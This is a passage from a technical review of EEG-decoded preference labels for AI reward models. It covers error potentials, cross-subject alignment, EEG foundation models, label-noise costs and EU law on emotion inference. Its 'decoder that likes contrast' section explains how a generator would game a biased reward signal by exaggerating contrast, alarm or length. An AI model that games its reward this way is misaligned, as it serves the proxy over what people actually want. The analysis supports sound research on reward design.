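To turn an error response into a preference label, a developer has to assume that whatever caused the response is something the person likes less. The evidence for that assumption is mixed, because errors in these experiments are usually also surprising.

In *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, Fava, Villani and Sabattini define error-related potentials as the brain's response to an unexpected action. In the turning-head recordings, the difference between errors and correct moves was a negative peak followed by a P300. The same two peaks appear when a rare sound interrupts a series of common ones, although nobody has made a mistake. Surprising stimuli can cause a similar response even when they are unrelated to the person's task.

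Experimenters usually make errors rare. In the Bremen calibration, 11% of the moves were wrong, and many cursor experiments use 20%. A decoder can do well on such data by detecting rare events. But an untrained agent makes mistakes most of the time, so its correct moves could be the surprising ones, and a decoder that responds to surprise would penalise them.

Rarity does not fully explain the response, though. In a study by Miltner and colleagues, which Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues include in their review, 18 people tried to press a button after exactly one second and then learned whether they had succeeded. Feedback that they had failed came half the time, so it was no rarer than feedback that they had succeeded, yet it still produced a negative peak at about 250 milliseconds. This suggests that the response depends on whether the outcome is good or bad, although people may also have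 expected to do better than they did.

The visibility and relevance of an event also seem to matter. Xu and colleagues' decoder recognised 77% of the errors in which the agent moved to a wrong square and 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed put. Nine of the ten errors it detected most reliably were wrong moves. Xu and colleagues suggest that some errors matter more to people than others, but a wrong move is also easier to see. In the driving study, the response to braking was much larger when people had to brake themselves than when software braked for them, although the car ahead did the same thing in both cases.

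Four fox pictures illustrate what happens if a decoder mainly follows surprise.

| Picture | Expected? | Does the designer like it? | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and much as she imagined | Yes | Yes | "No error", which fits |
| Five legs | No | No | "Error", which fits |
| A striking idea she hadn't thought of | No | Yes | "Error", which is wrong |
| The same dull composition as last time | Yes | No | "No error", which is wrong |

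If people like all the expected pictures in a test and dislike all the surprising ones, a decoder that detects only surprise will seem to detect preference. The test also needs many surprising pictures that people like and expected ones that they dislike. Without them, this decoder could pass the test, and a generator trained on its labels would make more conventional pictures.

Research on subjective judgements comes closer to measuring preference. Iwane and colleagues, whom the review mentions, looked for error-related potentials while people judged a robot arm's actions by purely personal criteria. If such responses are reliable, they could mark errors that not everyone would recognise. But these people still had a standard in mind before the robot moved, whereas the designer may only discover what she wants from the poster when she sees it.

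Comparing two good pictures is harder still, because if neither contains a mistake, the decoder might return error probabilities of 0.12 and 0.15, a difference that could easily be noise. Like the odour decoder, an error decoder is better suited to flagging bad outputs than to ranking good ones.

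## Making a decoder work on a new person

If annotators have to calibrate a decoder before every job, they save little labelling effort, so researchers have looked for ways to make one decoder work for everyone. Some differences between people's signals come from head anatomy and equipment, and better methods can partly correct for these. Those methods must preserve differences in taste, because a reward model needs them.

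### Why the same reaction looks different

Suppose the designer and a colleague like picture B equally. Their EEG can still differ for several reasons. The skull weakens and blurs the brain's signals, more in some people than in others. Each person's cortex also folds differently, and the voltage on the scalp depends on which way an active patch of cortex faces. The same activity can therefore raise the voltage at an electrode in one person and lower it in another. A cap that sits a centimetre further back changes what every electrode picks up. Resting rhythms also vary. Alpha may peak at 9 Hz in one person and 11 Hz in another, and some people produce very little of it.

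People can also reach the same opinion in different ways. The designer may check the fox's legs first, while her colleague takes in the whole picture and then thinks about drivers. Correcting for anatomy won't make their recordings match, because the brain activity itself was different.

If two people prefer different pictures, the decoder should return a different label for each of them. A good method therefore has to produce similar representations for people who agree and keep them distinct for people who disagree. Methods that match viewers of the same clip, such as CLISA, risk losing this distinction. If half the viewers loved the clip and half hated it, the training pushes the network to ignore the difference.

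### Euclidean alignment

He and Wu (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposed a simple correction that needs no labels from the new person. Write each trial as a matrix X with one row per channel and one column per time point. For each person separately, average the channel covariance over that person's N trials, then transform every trial:

R = (1/N) Σ XXᵀ, aligned X = R^(−1/2) X.

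The diagonal of R holds the variance of each channel, and the other entries measure how much each pair of channels rises and falls together. Multiplying by R^(−1/2) is the matrix version of dividing by a standard deviation. Afterwards, each person's average covariance is the identity matrix, so on average every channel has a variance of 1 and the channels are uncorrelated.

Take two electrodes, one on the left and one on the right, and divide R by the number of time points so that its entries are ordinary variances. Suppose both of the designer's channels have a variance of 10 and their covariance is 6, because the skull smears the same sources across both. Then

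aligned left = 0.375 × left − 0.125 × right,
aligned right = 0.375 × right − 0.125 × left.

A moment with 8 microvolts on the left and 4 on the right becomes 2.5 and 0.5. If her colleague's thicker skull halves every signal, his variances are 2.5 and his covariance is 1.5, so his weights are twice as large as hers, at 0.75 and −0.25. The same brain activity gives him 4 and 2 microvolts, which also become 2.5 and 0.5. A decoder trained on her aligned signals could now read his.

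Alignment cannot correct differences between people that don't change R. For example, if liking a picture strengthens the left channel in the designer and the right channel in someone else, both people can have the same R. Alignment then transforms their signals in the same way, and a decoder trained on one person gets the other's labels backwards.

Alignment can also remove a person's general level of enthusiasm. Suppose that at one electrode, liked pictures produce 12 units of power and disliked ones 8. For someone who likes half the pictures, the average is 10, and alignment turns the two values into 1.2 and 0.8. For someone who likes 90% of them, the average is 11.6, and the values become 1.03 and 0.69. Slight noise would then cause a decoder that reports "satisfied" above 1 to misjudge many of the pictures this person likes. Comparing one person's responses to two pictures avoids this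 problem, since 1.03 is still more than 0.69.

*Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wu, 2025) lists published gains from the method in 13 kinds of task. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 64.6% for error-related responses, from 64.6% to 68.8% for other event-related potentials, and from 88.0% to 93.5% in a study of emotion. Some gains for imagined movements exceeded 20 points. Wu is one of the method's inventors, and researchers seldom publish failed corrections, so the typical gain is probably smaller than the list suggests.

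Wu's own experiment used recordings of five people imagining movements of the left or right hand. A classical decoder reached 81.6% accuracy on a new person without any labelled trials from that person. Filtering and alignment raised the accuracy of EEGNet, a small neural network, from chance to 66%, but accuracy was 91.5% for one person and around 60% for two others. Alignment alone left the network at chance, and Wu did not report results for filtering alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from alignment.

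Alignment mixes the original channels, which makes it harder to see where on the head a decoder gets its information. Checks for muscle activity should therefore come before alignment.

### Riemannian recentring

An older method, Riemannian alignment, uses a different kind of average. Covariance matrices occupy a curved space because many tables of numbers cannot be covariances (a variance cannot be negative, for instance), and Riemannian geometry measures distances within that space. With a single channel, the distance between variances a and b is |ln(a/b)|, and the average is the geometric mean. For two trials with variances of 1 and 100, the ordinary average is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10, so a single high-variance trial, such as one with a clenched jaw, distorts the Riemannian average much less.

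If M is a person's Riemannian average, recentring replaces each trial's covariance matrix C with

M^(−1/2) C M^(−1/2),

which moves that average to the identity matrix. The result is a set of covariance matrices instead of cleaned-up signals, so it suits only classifiers built for such matrices.

The original version calculates M from resting periods or from trials without the target event. Wu cites an experiment on event-related potentials in which this version raised one classifier's accuracy from 51% to 87%, but it required knowing which of the new person's trials contained no target. For preference, a plain grey screen could serve as the reference, so no one would have to label a picture.

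### What the decoder may know about the new person

Alignment is a simple form of domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained on one set of data (the source domain) to suit another (the target domain). Other forms work inside the decoder. Adaptive batch normalisation replaces the averages and variances that a neural network learned from its training data with those of the new person's data. CORAL transforms the features of the training data so that their covariance matches that of the new data.

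| Method | Recordings of the new person | Labels from the new person |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained on others, unchanged | None | None |
| Euclidean alignment | Yes | None |
| Adaptive batch normalisation | Yes | None |
| Riemannian alignment | Yes | None with resting periods; otherwise which trials lack the target |
| Label alignment, which matches each class separately | Yes | Some in every class |
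| Calibration | Yes | Some in every class |

Only the unchanged decoder is strictly subject-independent. Papers often call the methods that use unlabelled recordings "calibration-free", which is fair in that the person never has to answer a question. In many experiments, though, the unlabelled recordings are the test recordings themselves. A developer can do the same when decoding a whole session after collecting it, but a system that must respond to the first picture has no recordings to average yet.

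Using more information to align the data does not always help. When Wu replaced Euclidean alignment with label alignment, the decoder did much worse, because a handful of labelled trials gave a poor estimate of each class's covariance.

### Short calibration

Calibration can correct a reversed response, which cannot be detected from unlabelled data, but doing so reliably takes many answers. Suppose a decoder is right on 60% of pairs for most people and on 40% for someone whose response is reversed. If the designer labels 25 pairs and the developer reverses the decoder's predictions whenever it gets most of them wrong, the developer will make the wrong decision about 15% of the time. With about a hundred pairs, the error rate falls to about 2%.

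The benefit also depends on the task. In Wu's experiment, 20 labelled trials raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 84.0%, and calibration helped only modestly in the fNIRS study in the previous section.

*EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared training a decoder on other people's labelled recordings with training it on a small labelled sample from the new person alone. It tested small networks and classical methods, as well as large models pretrained on unlabelled EEG. The table gives the best balanced accuracy in each group, with every part of the pretrained models trained further on the labelled recordings.

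| Task | Others' labels: small or classical | Others' labels: pretrained | Own labels: small or classical | Own labels: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement, two classes | 63.9% | 64.1% | 77.1% | 70.3% |
| P300 (target or not) | 78.5% | 77.3% | 69.0% | 65.5% |
| Emotion in SEED, three classes | 53.4% | 53.6% | 55.7% | 55.9% |

For imagined movements, a short sample of the new person's own data worked better than a larger amount of other people's data, perhaps because people imagine movements in different ways. For the P300, which varies less between people, the larger amount of other people's data worked better. For emotion, the closest of the three to preference, the choice made little difference. Calibrating with one labelled clip per emotion, about twelve minutes of film in total, gave about 56% accuracy, where guessing gives 33%.

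### Large models pretrained on EEG

EEG foundation models learn from unlabelled brain recordings before they are trained for a particular task, much as language models first learn from unlabelled text. During this pretraining, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of a recording. It might also learn how EEG normally varies between people and electrode caps, so that a developer needs fewer labels later.

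CBraMod, trained on about 27,000 hours of EEG, reconstructs the hidden voltages directly. LaBraM, trained on about 2,500 hours, converts short stretches of signal into entries in a learned codebook, then predicts the hidden entries. REVE, trained on about 61,000 hours, also receives the position of each electrode, which helps it handle caps with different layouts.

A developer can freeze such a model and train only a simple classifier on its output, which is called linear probing, or fine-tune the entire network on labelled data. Fine-tuning worked significantly better for most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. They point out that a network trained to reproduce raw voltages may use much of its capacity to reproduce noise.

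Pretraining data can also overlap with the test data. LaBraM and another model, EEGPT, were both pretrained on data that included SEED recordings. The labels were not included, but the models still had an advantage they would not have with a new annotator.

### The 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge

A competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested decoders on new people at an unusual scale. *EEG Foundation Challenge* (Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes 128-electrode recordings of more than 3,000 people aged 5 to 21. For the final test, contestants submitted code that was run on unpublished recordings of people who were not in the training data.

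In the first challenge, the software had to estimate how quickly a person responded when the contrast of a pattern on the screen changed. In the second, it had to predict a score for mental-health problems derived from a questionnaire that parents had filled in. The organisers measured the normalised error,

error = root-mean-square error / standard deviation of the true values.

Predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1, and perfect predictions give 0. Subtracting the squared error from 1 gives the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

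| | Predicting the average | Winning error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 1 | 0.887 | 21% |
| Mental-health score | 1 | 0.978 | 4% |

If response times had a standard deviation of 400 milliseconds, the winning entry would typically be off by 355 milliseconds instead of 400. The competition had 1,183 teams or individual entrants, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain such small gains.

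Even these results may overstate how well the decoders work. The EEG for the first challenge ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds after the change, which would often include the button press. Software could also use age, which affects how fast children respond. In the second challenge, the organisers forgot to shuffle the samples, and the 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition's *Final Leaderboard* acknowledges that some teams exploited this, since neighbouring samples usually came from the same person. Even so, only three teams scored below 0.99.

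A pretrained model from a KU Leuven team won the first challenge. The team trained it on more than eight million segments of EEG with 75% of each hidden, according to Yang's *Scaling EEG foundation models on VSC*. It was the only entry with an error below 0.90, and the runner-up scored 0.909. The team entered a small network in the second challenge.

Neither target is much like a preference. A response time has an exact true value, and the mental-health score describes a lasting trait, whereas a preference label concerns a brief reaction to one output. Still, the results show that a decoder may recover little from a new person's EEG, even after training on thousands of people.

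### Are the pretrained models better than small ones?

Early comparisons of EEG foundation models with smaller networks were discouraging. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) found that the foundation models improved on ordinary networks with about a thousandth as many parameters by only 0.5%. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler models often did about as well in clinical diagnosis, particularly when the new data differed from the training data. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, CBraMod had the best average rank, but EEGNet, with only about 2,000 parameters, came second, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

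Later benchmarks favour pretraining more clearly. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten pretrained models on 54 datasets, nearly always on held-out people. After full fine-tuning, nine of the ten ranked above EEGNet, with CBraMod and LaBraM in the top two places. When the models were frozen, five of the ten ranked below a conventional network trained from scratch, and REVE came third among the ten. The largest comparison, *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 pretrained models and 57 tasks. Pretrained models did best on most tasks, though some of the tests used people the decoders had been trained on.

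These findings are compatible because a model can rank first on many tasks by winning each of them narrowly, as the nearly identical figures for new people in the earlier table illustrate. Chen and colleagues also found that the benefit of pretraining became larger and more consistent with more labelled data for the task. Yang reports that pretrained models had no consistent advantage over compact networks in low-data or difficult transfer settings. So pretraining helps most when a developer already has many labelled recordings, and it has done less to remove the need for them. Anyone building a preference decoder would first have to collect EEG from many people along with their explicit choices.

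More unlabelled EEG should help somewhat. A network can use it to learn what brains have in common, but the recordings don't include which picture each person preferred. When Chen and colleagues increased a model's pretraining data without changing its design, accuracy kept rising. Making models larger had no consistent effect in their comparison, although Lu and colleagues found that larger models tended to rank higher.

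Most of the benchmark tasks, such as detecting seizures, identifying sleep stages and recognising imagined movements, have little to do with judging quality, because the correct answer does not depend on the person's opinion. The closest tasks are recognising emotions and detecting error-related potentials. Lu and colleagues list arousal in DEAP and error-related potentials among the hardest tasks in their benchmark. The robot-arm studies were more successful at detecting error-related potentials in new people, but they used a different dataset and trained decoders specifically for it.

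### Measuring what an audience shares

Instead of adapting a decoder to each person, researchers can measure how similarly a group responds. Suppose x(t) is one viewer's EEG at all electrodes at time t. Software combines the electrodes into a single signal,

y(t) = w·x(t),

using the same weights w for every viewer, and chooses w so that the viewers' signals correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation over all pairs of viewers is the inter-subject correlation. Twelve viewers form 66 pairs. The measure needs no labels, because the viewers serve as a reference for one another.

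Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, recorded 12 people watching 20 Super Bowl advertisements. Using the three strongest shared signals, they found a correlation of 0.81 between the similarity of the viewers' neural responses to an advertisement and its average rating in a large online survey. The correlation with the 12 viewers' own average ratings was 0.51. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 20 advertisements, and the difference between them was barely significant (p = 0.047).

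Dmochowski and colleagues suggest that the quick, shared part of the brain's response reflects what most people like, while personal opinions take longer to form and leave no consistent trace in the EEG. If so, the method would predict a population's preferences well but an individual's poorly. But the 12 viewers' ratings correlated 0.77 with those of the large audience, so asking a dozen people to rate each advertisement would have predicted its reception about as well as recording their EEG.

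The same researchers showed 16 people an episode of *The Walking Dead*. Scenes with more similar responses across viewers had drawn more tweets during the original broadcast (a correlation of 0.40), and similarity over the preceding three minutes correlated 0.60 with the size of the television audience. The tweets included complaints as well as praise, so the researchers acknowledge that the measure may track interest rather than liking. Earlier studies had found more similar responses during exciting and unpleasant scenes, so a video generator rewarded for inter-subject correlation could learn to add such scenes whether or not viewers like them.

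*Spatiotemporal consistency of neural responses to repeatedly presented video stimuli* supports the link with population preferences using a related measure, the similarity of neural responses when people watch the same commercial more than once. Its prediction model also worked on commercials left out of the fitting, in data from two separate groups of viewers. However, repeated viewing makes each score take longer to collect, and an annotator's reaction to a joke may fade with repetition.

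The evidence is less favourable for individuals. In *Cortical Response Similarities Predict which Audiovisual Clips Individuals Viewed*, Bridwell, Roth and colleagues (2015) used shared responses to identify which clip a person had watched, but found no relation between those responses and how much people liked the clips.

A reward model could use inter-subject correlation as an average score for each video or piece of music. If a dozen viewers' responses are more alike for clip B than for clip A, the training set gets the label "B preferred to A", without calibration for any viewer. This fits the basic Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that everyone shares the same scores. The method works less well for text, because people read at different speeds and their signals do not line up in time. It is also less suited to still pictures, which produce only a brief response to compare.

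Like any group average, the score loses the designer's preference. If she alone prefers the unsettling fox, her response may lower the group's correlation slightly, but a loose electrode or a moment's inattention would do the same. A developer who wants a generator to suit most viewers might accept that loss. A generator that adapts to its user needs labels from that user, and so far clicks provide them more reliably.

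## How accurate a decoded label must be

A decoder can be wrong about some pictures because a reward model averages over many labels. Many poor labels can replace a smaller number of good ones, as long as the errors are random. If the errors depend on some property of the pictures, adding labels only trains the reward model to respond more strongly to that property.

### What random errors cost

Suppose the decoder returns the opposite of what the person would have clicked with probability e, whatever the two pictures are. The label "A preferred to B" can then arise in two ways. Either the person preferred A and the decoder was right, or the person preferred B and the decoder was wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

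P(label is A) = e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

At 60% accuracy, the error rate e is 0.4. A picture with a one-point lead, which people would choose 73% of the time, is then labeled as preferred only 55% of the time. An ordinary reward model fitted to these labels would estimate that lead at 0.19 points and a three-point lead at 0.37. It would still rank the pictures correctly, because e is below one half, but it would badly understate the differences between them.

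Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this by changing the loss. DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the correction also works for reward models:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss with this label − e × loss with the opposite label) / (1 − 2e).

In the first section's example, the ordinary loss was 0.31 when the label agreed with a one-point lead and 1.31 when it did not. With e = 0.4, the corrected losses are −1.69 and 3.31. If the person really prefers the leading picture, the decoder agrees 60% of the time, and the average corrected loss is 0.6 × (−1.69) + 0.4 × 3.31 = 0.31, the same as with a correct label. The correction removes the bias, but each label now has a much larger effect on the model, and only more labels can average out the resulting noise.

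Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained model's error is at most on the order of 1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n), where e is the probability that a label is wrong, d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. To keep that limit the same as with error-free labels, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Accuracy per pair | Decoded labels needed to replace one click |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 |
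| 80% | 2.8 |
| 70% | 6.3 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 57% | 51 |
| 55% | 100 |

The proof assumes a simple type of model, training data that cover the relevant outputs, and the same known error rate for every pair. Estimating that rate requires explicit answers, such as clicks. If a decoder's labels match 60% of a thousand clicks, its true accuracy could still be anywhere from 57% to 63%, and the factor anywhere from 51 to 15.

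The table also slightly understates how many decoded labels are needed to replace one click, because its factors are exact only for evenly matched pictures. Random errors make it harder to tell how strongly people prefer one picture. If people would choose the better picture 95% of the time, replacing one click takes about 130 labels at 60% accuracy.

### From one picture to a pair

Most of the studies in earlier sections tested whether a decoder could classify a single clip, whereas a reward model needs comparisons. Suppose the decoder's scores for liked and disliked pictures follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and that it calls a picture "liked" if the score is above the midpoint. Each average lies half the gap away from that midpoint. When the decoder compares a liked picture with a disliked one, it can use the whole gap, but the noise in the two scores combines and grows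 by a factor of √2. The net gain is therefore also √2:

accuracy per pair = Φ(√2 × z), where accuracy per picture = Φ(z)

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An accuracy of 57% per picture, about what the HDR video decoders reached on new people, corresponds to z = 0.18 and becomes 60% per pair. That halves the number of labels needed.

Comparisons within one person also cancel stable differences between people. If those differences caused half the variance in the scores, removing them would raise accuracy per pair to about 64%.

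These figures apply when the person likes one picture and dislikes the other. The difference in how much they like two competent fox posters is much smaller. If it is a quarter as large, accuracy per pair falls to 52.5%, and it takes about 400 labels to replace one click.

### Asking 25 viewers instead of one

A developer could also show each pair to many people and take a majority vote of their decoded labels. With 25 viewers and 57% accuracy for each viewer's label, the majority is right about 76% of the time, if the errors are independent and everyone prefers the same picture. Reaching 90% would take about 83 viewers.

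Even under those conditions, voting wastes information. By the formula above, a voted label with 76% accuracy is worth (2 × 0.76 − 1)² = 0.27 clicks. If the same 25 people each looked at a different pair, their labels would together be worth 25/51, or 0.49 clicks, and the reward model would be trained on more pictures.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because everyone looks at the same two pictures and the same software decodes all the recordings. If picture A is brighter, the difference in brightness may mislead the decoder in the same direction for every viewer. With a correlation of only 0.1 between viewers' errors, the majority of 25 is right about 65% of the time, and adding more viewers cannot raise that above about 67%.

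Viewers also differ in which option they prefer. If 60% of them prefer B, a single decoded label has a 51.4% chance of being B, and the majority of 25 labels is B only about 56% of the time.

Such splits are common. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers. A user with average tastes would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. Similarly, 46% dislike emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter answers. These shares come from a statistical model, and some of the variation may come from the same people wanting different things on different days.

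Pooling could work better within groups of like-minded people. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, a 2026 analysis of Arena votes, five separate rankings of chatbots fitted the votes far better than one overall ranking. But a developer would need explicit choices, or very many decoded ones, to tell which group a new viewer belongs to.

### A decoder that likes contrast

Suppose that in every pair, one picture has more contrast than the other, and that viewers prefer the one with more contrast in 60 pairs out of 100. A decoder picks the picture with more contrast 90% of the time, regardless of what the viewer thinks. It is right in 90% of the first 60 pairs and 10% of the other 40:

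0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%.

This decoder has the same 58% accuracy as a decoder whose errors are random would have in this comparison. With random errors, the higher-contrast picture would be labeled as preferred in 51.6% of pairs, and the correction would recover the true 60%. The biased decoder labels it as preferred in 90% of pairs. A reward model trained on those labels scores the higher-contrast picture 2.2 points above the other, compared with 0.4 points if it were trained on the viewers' own choices. Ten times as many labels would make the 2.2 estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

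The generator then learns to raise the contrast. At first this may help, since a fox that stands out from a dark road makes a better warning. Later the road turns solid black and the fox solid white, and viewers prefer the picture with more contrast in only 20% of pairs. The decoder still picks that picture 90% of the time, so its accuracy is now 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, much worse than tossing a coin. A penalty for drifting too far from the original generator would slow this down, but the generator would still learn to raise the contrast.

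A decoder that responded to arousal would make the posters more alarming in the same way. For text, the likely confound is length. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average user prefers an answer one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. A decoder trained on explicit choices could therefore learn to detect long reading times and exaggerate people's real preference for longer answers.

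Two checks would expose the contrast decoder. Random errors at a rate of 42% can't make any kind of picture win more than 58% of its comparisons, so a 90% win rate for higher-contrast pictures proves that the errors are not random. A weaker bias could stay within that limit, but it should show up if the developer measures accuracy separately on pairs where people chose the higher-contrast picture and pairs where they chose the lower-contrast one. For this decoder, the two accuracies are 90% and 10%, which average to 50%, the same as chance.

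Some errors are easy to repair. If the decoder tends to favour whichever picture came second, the developer can randomise the order, or use a loss like the one in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014), which allows a different error rate for each of the two answers. Errors that depend on the pictures are harder to repair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance of a reversed label from features of each item. It proves that the corrected loss has the same best solution as training on clean preferences, but its guarantee of fast learning from flipped labels holds only if training starts from a reward model or policy that is already accurate. In the simulations of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a method that gives less weight to suspicious labels reduced the relative error of ordinary DPO by 0.25 when flips were random and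 by 0.14 when they depended on features. The researchers tuned every method on clean labels. A developer would need a source of such labels too, because decoded labels alone cannot show whether viewers prefer high-contrast pictures or the decoder is biased towards them.

### People and AI judges as a yardstick

Explicit labels are also far from perfect. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which two people comparing chatbot answers agreed about 81% of the time, excluding ties. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which argument was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time.

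The decoder's 57% accuracy is how often its output matches the same person's own answer, while the 56% is how often two different people agree. The similar figures therefore don't show that the decoder is about as good as a person. A fairer comparison would be with how often someone gives the same answer when they see a pair again.

The decoder's errors add to the disagreement between people. If all annotators shared one true preference and made independent mistakes, an 81% agreement rate between two of them would mean that each was right about 89% of the time. Learning the shared preference would then take 1.6 times as many clicks as with perfect annotators, or about 80 times as many labels (1.6 × 51) if the labels were decoded at 57% accuracy.

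However, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced most disagreements between annotators to vague requests and matters of style rather than error. A label that contradicts the majority may be right for the person who gave it. Decoded labels could in principle be most useful in these cases, because an AI judge has no information about the individual viewer.

Few sources of labels for average preferences are cheaper than AI judges, which are often fairly accurate. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 56% agreement between two people, because a majority's preference varies less than one person's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared judges and people on equal terms and found that people did better overall on all three benchmarks. AI judges also share errors with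 one another, as viewers of the same picture do. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgements of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight AI judges did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

Adding a decoded label to a judge's verdict changes little. If the judge is right 72% of the time, the decoder 60%, and their errors are independent, one decoded label should never reverse the judge's verdict. The probability that the judge is right rises to 79% if the two agree and falls to 63% if they disagree. Reversing the verdict would take three decoded labels against it.

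Clicks are also an efficient way to learn one person's tastes. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a system that picks the best of ten chatbots' answers for each user. After 40 choices by a user, it had closed 58% of the gap between picking from the request alone and picking with complete information about the user's tastes. An EEG decoder with 60% accuracy would need about a thousand choices to collect the same information, or nearly three hours of the user looking at pairs for ten seconds each.

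### What a recording session is worth

Suppose it takes half an hour to fit the designer's cap, check the electrodes and explain the task, and she then looks at pairs for 90 minutes at ten seconds each, producing 540 labels. At 60% accuracy, they are as informative as about 22 explicit labels. If an explicit label costs a dollar, the low end of the price quoted in the first section, the session's labels are worth $22, which must cover two hours of her time, a technician and the equipment. At 80% accuracy, they would be worth about $194, which might just cover those expenses.

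Decoding saves the time it takes to answer, but not the time it takes to look. Leaving out the preparation, decoded labels provide more information per hour than explicit ones only if

accuracy > ½ × (1 + √(viewing time / (viewing time + answering time))).

| Time to look at a pair | Extra time to answer | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 96% |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 85% |
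| 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 61% |

The first row covers an ordinary annotator who answers with a click, and the last covers someone with severe paralysis who needs minutes to spell out an answer. For the second person, even a mediocre decoder could be worthwhile if its errors were random. The calculation also changes for people who would be looking at the outputs anyway and are wearing a headset or wristband for another reason, because the developer doesn't have to pay for their viewing time.

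Recording these signals also raises a consent problem. An annotator wearing an EEG cap can't choose which reactions to reveal, as someone who clicks can. The recording also contains much more than a preference, sometimes enough to identify the person, as in the flicker experiment. Before consenting, annotators would need to know how long the company keeps the recordings and what else it might later decode from them.

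### Paid annotators and EU law

In the European Union, decoding the reactions of paid annotators may well be illegal. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans using AI systems to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It makes no exception for annotators who consent. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

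The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret the ban broadly, though they are not binding on courts. They count satisfaction and surprise as emotions, and EEG and heartbeats as biometric data from which a system might infer them. A workplace can be any physical or virtual space where people, including contractors and volunteers, do assigned tasks. A company that pays people to wear EEG caps while software labels their reactions "satisfied" seems to meet every condition for the ban to apply.

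The company could reply that it decodes preferences, not emotions. The guidelines warn against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, but a decoder that outputs only "prefers B" is a less clear case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes similar uncertainty about whether the ban covers intentions. It also points out that the Act's preamble refers to the narrower definition of biometric data in EU data protection law, which requires that the data can identify a person. EEG data often can, so relying on this definition may not help the company much.

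A better defence is that the Act does not apply to research and development on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service, or to systems built solely for scientific research. A university experiment with paid participants should therefore be exempt from the ban, though not from data protection law. A company could argue that its reward model is still under development, but a decoder it uses every day to produce labels is arguably already in service. The exemption therefore probably covers a pilot study better than routine annotation.

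Monitoring annotators for boredom would normally fall under the ban, but monitoring them for tiredness is easier to justify because the guidelines treat fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) separately protects crowdworkers by forbidding digital labour platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. It covers work done in the EU wherever the platform is based, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reads the ban as absolute, even if workers consent. The directive's definition of monitoring includes collecting personal data to monitor activities in the work environment, which weakens any objection from a platform that its decoder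 produces labels and doesn't monitor anyone.

Neither ban covers people who use a generator for their own purposes, outside work and education. The AI Act still classes emotion recognition used on them as high-risk, which creates duties such as risk management and human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendment did not suspend the existing bans. For now, a company could therefore find it easier to offer a decoder to its customers than to use one on its annotators.

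## Reward models and generators guided by EEG so far

Only a few experiments have turned EEG into preference labels for generated text or pictures, and the three most direct recorded 10 to 21 people each. How much these experiments show depends on what information the decoder could use besides a person's preference, and on whether software given only the text or picture would have done just as well.

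### Film reviews that contain their own label

Harada and Oseki wanted to train a language model on preferences decoded while people read. No suitable recordings existed, so they used ZuCo, a public dataset in which 12 people read about 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time. The readers tried to work out whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative, but they never compared two sentences or chose between them.

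Harada and Oseki took their preference labels from the dataset's own sentiment labels. They paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and always counted the positive sentence as preferred. The labels therefore describe the sentiment of the sentence rather than the reader's own preference, since someone who hated a film can still recognise a sentence about it as praise.

The decoder was an eight-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3. It received the text and 840 EEG measurements per word, taken while the reader's eyes rested on that word. The table shows how often the decoder gave the positive sentence the higher score, where guessing would give 50%.

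| Input | Llama 3 | Llama 3, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
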